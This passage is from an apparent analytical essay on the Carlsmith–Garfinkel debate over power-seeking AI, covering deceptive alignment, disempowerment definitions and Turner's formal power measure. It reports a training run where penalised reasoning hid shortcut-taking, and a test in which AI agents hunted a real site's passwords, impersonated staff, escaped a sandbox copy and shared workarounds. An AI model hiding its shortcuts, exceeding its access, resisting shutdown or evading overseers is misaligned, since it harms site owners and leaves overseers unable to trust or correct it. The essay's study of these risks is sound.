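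Carlsmith called this possibility one of his main sources of optimism, but he saw two difficulties. The aversion has to survive as the system becomes more capable, and it has to cover the right things. A system that has learned never to murder might freeze people cryonically instead. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. When one harmful plan is off limits, a capable planner looks for the closest plan that is still allowed.

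Garfinkel ended this part of the review with another engineering comparison, between trousers and aeroplanes. Someone could easily make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers ends in an explosion. Aeroplanes, by contrast, crash unless people work hard to prevent it. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a crashing aeroplane or exploding trousers. Carlsmith liked the comparison and said that if power-seeking isn't a natural failure for APS systems, "things are really looking up".

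### Good behaviour with bad motives

Carlsmith worried much more that trainers would reward good behaviour with a bad motive behind it than that they would reward visibly terrible behaviour. Suppose a company trains an AI scientist, and early in training the system acquires the goal of learning as much science as possible. It later realises that people would stop it if it seized resources now, so it behaves well and waits until they can't. From then on, training rewards it for looking harmless. The system never makes the clumsy attempts at conquest that Garfinkel expected people to notice.

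Carlsmith acknowledged that this is a fairly specific story. The system has to acquire a power-hungry objective before it has learned to be harmless, its incentives have to favour waiting, and people have to miss the deception. He said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

In the thread, Garfinkel answered this kind of worry by saying he expected people to see some failed or harmless attempts at deception before any system could deceive them catastrophically. This expectation again depends on gradual progress, with countless training runs for many different systems over several years.

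Another questioner, Ofer, tested this by asking what would happen if Facebook trained a newsfeed algorithm to keep users engaged and kept making it more powerful. Garfinkel expected addiction and polarisation but no plot against humanity. He assumed that the algorithm's reward would cover a single browsing session, giving it little reason to scheme over the long term, and he thought it would do something conspicuous long before it became deadly. Ofer replied that Facebook cares whether users return next month, so it has an incentive to reward long-term results. He also pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid conduct that was unacceptable and conspicuous. The outcome depends on whether the algorithm does something alarming before it learns to avoid alarming people, and Ofer didn't think anyone could be very confident either way.

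Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives some evidence of how warning signs can fade (main passage posted by Cheng, 2026, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Over the run, shortcut-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

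If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

Garfinkel could fairly count part of this in his favour, since a mild form of concealment appeared in a small training run and researchers measured it. But a developer who tracked only what the model wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. Early warnings help only if people respond by fixing the cause, and the obvious response, punishing whatever looks bad, can hide the cause instead. The figures don't show that the model had a hidden motive, though, because a model can learn to leave something out of its reasoning without planning to gain anything by it.

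### When seeking power would make sense

Carlsmith has since acknowledged that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his report. He still thinks it's reasonable to expect a misaligned APS system to seek power on *some* inputs. But the system may never encounter those inputs, and we also have to consider its abilities, its other motives and the options people leave open to it to predict what it will do in practice.

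He took this up in 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea "too amorphous" in some earlier work. The essay sets out three groups of conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him:

- **Agency:** plans drive the system's behaviour, it sticks to them, and it considers plans for gaining power.
- **Motivation:** it cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to steal extra computing power, however useful that would be.
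- **Incentives:** all things considered, seeking power looks better to the system than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet something close to the agency and motivation conditions, because useful AI workers need to plan and get things done. He finds the case for the incentive condition much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

He explains incentives with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She sees an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live on the run. One simple way to write her decision is that she steals only if

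*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

where *p* is her chance of success, *A* is how much she values the money in those circumstances, *I* is her aversion to lying and stealing, *F* is how bad failure would be for her, and *S* is how satisfied she is with her present job. Suppose *A* = 100, *I* = 20, *F* = 60 and *S* = 30. At even odds, the left side is 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, so she stays honest. If she is 99 per cent sure of success, it is 0.99 × 80 − 0.01 × 60 = 78.6, and she steals.

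The money would be equally useful to her in both cases, so we can't predict what she will do from its usefulness alone. The formula can also represent Garfinkel's point about murder. If *I* were 100, she would refuse even if she were certain to succeed.

The classic argument is strongest when a system can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system is unlikely to fail, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out, so even a modest desire for what power would bring may be enough to make it seek power. Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligent system could plausibly have such an advantage if capabilities rise extremely fast. Without that advantage, he sees no clean argument that a system would seek power, only a set of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This brings him substantially closer to Garfinkel. But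 Carlsmith thinks many AI systems together could also be in a position to take over, so the danger doesn't require one dominant system, and he expects that by default humanity will be left exposed in some such way.

A recent experiment gives an idea of how current systems behave when they are told to persist. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the safety research company Trajectory Labs. The company asked Gemini 4 Argon agents for the official answers to nonexistent questions from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI. It also told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for administrator passwords and evaluation logs.

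Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel through which the agents could message its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages. In some of the messages, they posed as real employees. The next day, Trajectory Labs moved the test to a local copy of the site. Some agents recognised it as a copy, looked up the real site's address and went back. Agents also used a software package cache as a message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions.

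This is hard to reconcile with the idea that today's training reliably keeps models from even considering such conduct. It fits Garfinkel's other expectation better, since the agents acted conspicuously and people caught them early. It provides little evidence of how often agents would do this on ordinary tasks, because Trajectory Labs gave them an impossible task and forbade them to give up. The agents were also trying to get the passwords to finish an assigned job, and whether that counts as seeking power depends on how broadly we use the term.

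## Power and disempowerment: what the words cover and whether they can be measured

In the Open Philanthropy review, Garfinkel objected that he couldn't tell which outcomes Carlsmith would count as the "permanent disempowerment of ~all of humanity". He was also unsure how serious an act must be to make a system PS-misaligned, and what a trillion dollars of damage would consist of. He didn't object to the word "power" as such.

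Some outcomes clearly count as disempowerment, such as AI systems killing everyone, or a government made up entirely of AI systems imprisoning people and ignoring their wishes. Carlsmith replied that these were close to the typical cases he imagined. He would also include futures in which nobody persecutes people but they lack the resources and opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on the cosmic scale he expects would otherwise be possible.

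With that addition, people can be disempowered without becoming worse off than they are today. Suppose that in 200 years people control ten times the resources they control now, while AI systems control a million times as much as people do now. People would be richer than ever but would control only about 0.001% of the total. Carlsmith worries that humans will have very little "resource-weighted influence" over the future compared with what was possible. This future could be a disaster by that standard, even though someone comparing it with the present might call it a success.

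### Emulated minds, a benign dictator and a slow loss

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by "ems", emulations of human brains on computers. To bring the case closer to AI, Garfinkel supposed that very good imitation learning had produced the ems. He asked whether humanity would have lost power in such a world, and he could see a case for either answer.

Carlsmith said that whether a takeover by ems would disempower humans depends partly on whether ems are human. He tends to think literal emulations are, in which case humans still hold the power. If they aren't, he would ask how intentional the change was. The ems might have taken over through a long series of trades that benefited everyone involved, even though most people wouldn't have wanted the result on reflection. Carlsmith called this something of an edge case for his definitions, but said it could matter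 in practice.

Garfinkel also imagined a benign dictator, an AI system that acts as if it cares about human welfare and inequality but resists attempts to shut it down or modify it. The median person has about as much freedom as today. The system is PS-misaligned because its designers didn't want a ruler they couldn't remove. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans can still direct "tons of resources" as they want. But the people in the example above can also do that, with ten times today's resources. Unless "tons" means a large share of the total, they aren't disempowered by this test, even though they are by the one about influence over the future.

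Finally, Garfinkel asked whether people could lose power gradually, with some AI systems removing one "unit" of human agency this year and others removing another next year. Carlsmith thought this could happen, but he was more optimistic that people would notice a slow loss and work together to stop it. He put most weight on two faster scenarios. In one, a particular group of AI systems gains a decisive advantage. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over a short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion.

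Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues have since argued that the slow version is a substantial risk. In their abstract, quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, they say that machines could outcompete people in almost every role in society, and that people could lose their influence as a result. This could happen without AI systems seeking power in a coordinated way. If no system sought power at all, the outcome would fall outside Carlsmith's argument, which requires that misaligned power-seeking cause the disempowerment.

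Part of the difficulty is that people can lose several different things. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. A basketball coach has power over the players too, but they have agreed to it and it serves their interests.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
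- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The benign dictator disenfranchises humanity without incapacitating anyone. Whether it also dominates people depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales adds that AI systems could gain a great deal of power without humans losing theirs, so a forecast that AI systems will become powerful isn't by itself a forecast that humans will be disempowered. The most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful.

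### How an unclear outcome distorts an estimate

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 per cent chance that AI systems kill or imprison everyone, a 15 per cent chance of a benign dictator and a 75 per cent chance that people stay in charge. She considers only the first outcome a catastrophe. If "disempowerment" excludes the benign dictator, she should give it a probability of 10 per cent, with a 100 per cent chance of catastrophe if it happens. If the word includes the dictator, she should give it 25 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if it happens. Her overall probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent under both definitions.

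If she changes the meaning halfway through, she gets the wrong answer even though her beliefs about the future are the same. If she includes the dictator when she estimates disempowerment but pictures only extinction when she estimates catastrophe, she gets 25 per cent. If she makes the opposite mistake, she gets 4 per cent.

Two forecasters can also give different numbers because they picture different outcomes. This may explain some of the gap between Carlsmith's 95 per cent and Garfinkel's 75 per cent for Catastrophe, but some of it probably comes from moral questions. Garfinkel pointed out that humans who kept control might enslave AI systems or create ones that suffer, so it could conceivably be better for humans to lose power by accident than to keep it.

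The trillion-dollar threshold in the High-impact failures premise is also unclear. Garfinkel didn't know whether to imagine a financial crash, a pandemic, wrecked infrastructure or a policy that slows economic growth. Some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others, and he would rather have skipped the premise and estimated the likelihood of disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", for instance by running their own successful economy and expanding into space much faster than humans.

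### Garfinkel's alternative wording

When Garfinkel gave his 15 per cent for Alignment difficulty, he noted that some PS-misalignment might be mild, and that he was assuming some minimum level of seriousness. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* includes his example of a mild case, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains willing to follow human instructions. Carlsmith accepted that not all misaligned power-seeking is especially worrying, but chose not to narrow the term further.

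Garfinkel's own summary of the argument used a different term, "misaligned power-granting action", for an action that has a good chance of giving an AI system substantial power over some humans and that strongly conflicts with what the system's designers or users want. Killing someone to avoid being switched off could be an example. The new term is an improvement because it specifies whom the power is over and excludes trivial cases. It also lets people identify a dangerous act without first working out the system's objectives. "Substantial" is still vague, but it is easier to argue about whether a particular act gives a system substantial power than about whether humanity as a whole has lost power.

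He also proposed defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Developers would then face the problem of building systems that "can figure out how to seize power but choose not to". Carlsmith liked that description of the problem but had two objections to the definition. He had deliberately measured capabilities against today's world, so that a system could still count as APS in a future where everyone's defences had improved and it couldn't gain much power. He also wanted to exclude systems that only produce plans, such as a language model that writes a business plan on request, and the new definition would include them.

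His second objection is correct about definitions, but the distinction offers limited protection because a company can connect a plan-writing model to software that carries out the model's plans. The combination may meet Carlsmith's definition.

### Is power useful by definition?

In his report, Carlsmith defines power as roughly "the type of thing that helps a wide variety of agents" pursue many different objectives in a given environment. He later says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". He also suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking".

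If power is defined as whatever helps with most objectives, the claim that power helps with most objectives is trivially true. The definition doesn't settle which real things are power in this sense or whether AI systems will try to get them by harmful means, so the dispute moves to those questions. Carlsmith himself insists that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim.

A delivery robot that charges its battery before a long round gains power in Carlsmith's sense, because a full battery would help with almost any errand. Nobody would want to stop it. His examples of worrying behaviour, which include hacking, impersonating people and weakening human institutions, are very different. A general argument that AI systems will seek power might hold only for harmless behaviour like charging a battery.

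Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that the usual case for AI risk depends on an ambiguity of this kind. They distinguish three meanings of power:

- **Resource control:** control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
- **Goal robust power:** being in a position to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change.
- **Goal agnostic power:** being in a position to achieve many of the goals that an observer thinks the agent might have.

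Carlsmith's definition is closest to the goal-agnostic meaning. Levinstein and Rushing think that a capable system with a distant goal will predictably seek goal-robust power, but that the main danger to humanity comes from resource control. The American presidency, for example, brings enormous control over resources but would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball. An AI system with the goal of calculating π might seize the world's chip factories, or its goal might be better served by a healthy economy that keeps inventing better chips. They conclude that nobody can tell whether a system will seek dangerous power without knowing its goal and its abilities. They put the chance that an advanced system will seek such power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 per cent.

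Other agents also affect which things are worth controlling. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek. The hiders learned to lock away ramps that were of no obvious use to them, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over walls. The hiders gained an advantage by reducing the seekers' options, which a definition of power based only on an agent's own options can leave out.

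### Turner's measure

The best-known attempt to make the idea precise is by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who thank Garfinkel, among others, for feedback. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *R* is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in.
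- *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect in total, starting from *s*.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much, and so on.
- E means the average over many reward functions, drawn from some chosen distribution.

Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into something like an average reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

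Suppose a state leads only to one end state, which the agent can never leave. If the end state's reward is *r*, the agent collects γ*r* + γ²*r* + …, which equals γ*r*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. If we draw rewards independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average of *r* is 1/2, so the state's power is 1/2.

A state that leads to three end states has more power than one that leads to fewer, because the agent can choose the best of them. If each end state's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4, and the best of *k* averages *k*/(*k* + 1). The average is 3/4 whether the three end states are rooms in a locked house or ways of governing a country. The formula measures how many good options the agent has and doesn't include other people.

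Turner and colleagues use this approach to show why an agent might avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. The highest reward goes to the "off" state in six of them and to one of the other states in 18, so staying on is best in three-quarters of cases. Their theorems extend this result to many larger environments. Under certain conditions, if one choice offers options that include a copy of the other's, at least as many rearrangements of any rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

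Turner and colleagues found an exception, so this isn't true by definition. In one small environment, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3. The route to the lower-power state is still better for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the other route is usually a detour. Power in their sense is useful on average, but the drawbacks of getting it can outweigh the benefits.

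Turner and colleagues cautioned that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems cover agents that act optimally, which real trained systems rarely do. The researchers conjectured that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledged that they didn't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower anyone else.

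In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further, writing that most agents' goals conflict with ours, so the theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". He has since rejected an assumption behind this reading, that a reward function specifies an AI system's goal. He now thinks of rewards as signals that shape what a system learns during training. If he is right, the share of reward functions that favour staying on doesn't directly show what share of trained systems will try to stay on.

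### Counting sheep in Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a reworked version of his 2024 paper on these theorems, Thorstad argues that the case for AI risk needs a much stronger claim than they provide. The claim is that many AI systems would seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose its own if they succeeded. An agent may try to keep its options open in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

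In his most striking objection, he replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. With 999 such states, entering Dreamland gives the agent a power of 0.999 in the uniform example, compared with 3/4 for staying in the world. The reasoning that implied the agent would avoid being switched off now implies that it would enter Dreamland.

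If this conclusion were right, there would be an easy way to make AI systems safe. The more natural reply is that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the method of counting states that produced the worrying result. Garfinkel's toy car example raises a similar doubt about counting.

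Thorstad also objects to using rearranged rewards to predict behaviour. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those numbers swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but argued that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This might be true, but the evidence would have to come from how training works.

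In the 2024 version, Thorstad made the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. His criticisms concern the step from a result about possible rewards to a forecast about real systems, not the mathematics. Garfinkel thought the classic argument failed at the same step.

### Measuring what people can still do

More recent proposals measure human power directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about an AI assistant that helps one person while another is nearby. It measures the bystander's loss of power by how much less their actions influence what happens next. Suppose the bystander has two buttons that open different doors. If the assistant starts opening the same door whichever button is pressed, the bystander has lost all influence over the doors. This measure captures something that Turner's formula leaves out, but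 influence over a cupboard door can count for as much as influence over the way out of a burning building.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a person who takes advice from an AI system, and sets four conditions for a measure of power. The measure must not depend on a distribution of possible reward functions, which rules out averages like Turner's. It must track the ability to change outcomes and ignore the luck of having good ones within reach. It must assign zero power to an adviser whose messages have no effect, and assign an adviser whom the person always obeys as much power as a system that acts directly. Finally, it must allow the person's loss to be calculated by subtracting what actually happens from what they could have attained at the start. Under this proposal, the person's power is what they can still secure for themselves, while the adviser's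 power includes its capacity to do damage.

Other researchers want AI systems to use such a measure as their objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures human power by the range of goals people can attain, taking into account what they know about the AI system's actions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores a similar objective and warns that a system that tries to increase human power might manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to let them pause or destroy it.

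Such a system could resemble Garfinkel's benign dictator. Suppose a person could attain 700 out of 1,000 possible goals before the system took charge and 900 afterwards, but could no longer help vote it out. They would have gained power by a simple count of attainable goals. To call this disempowerment, we would have to give the one lost option more weight than the 200 or so gained, and we can't determine whether we should by counting.
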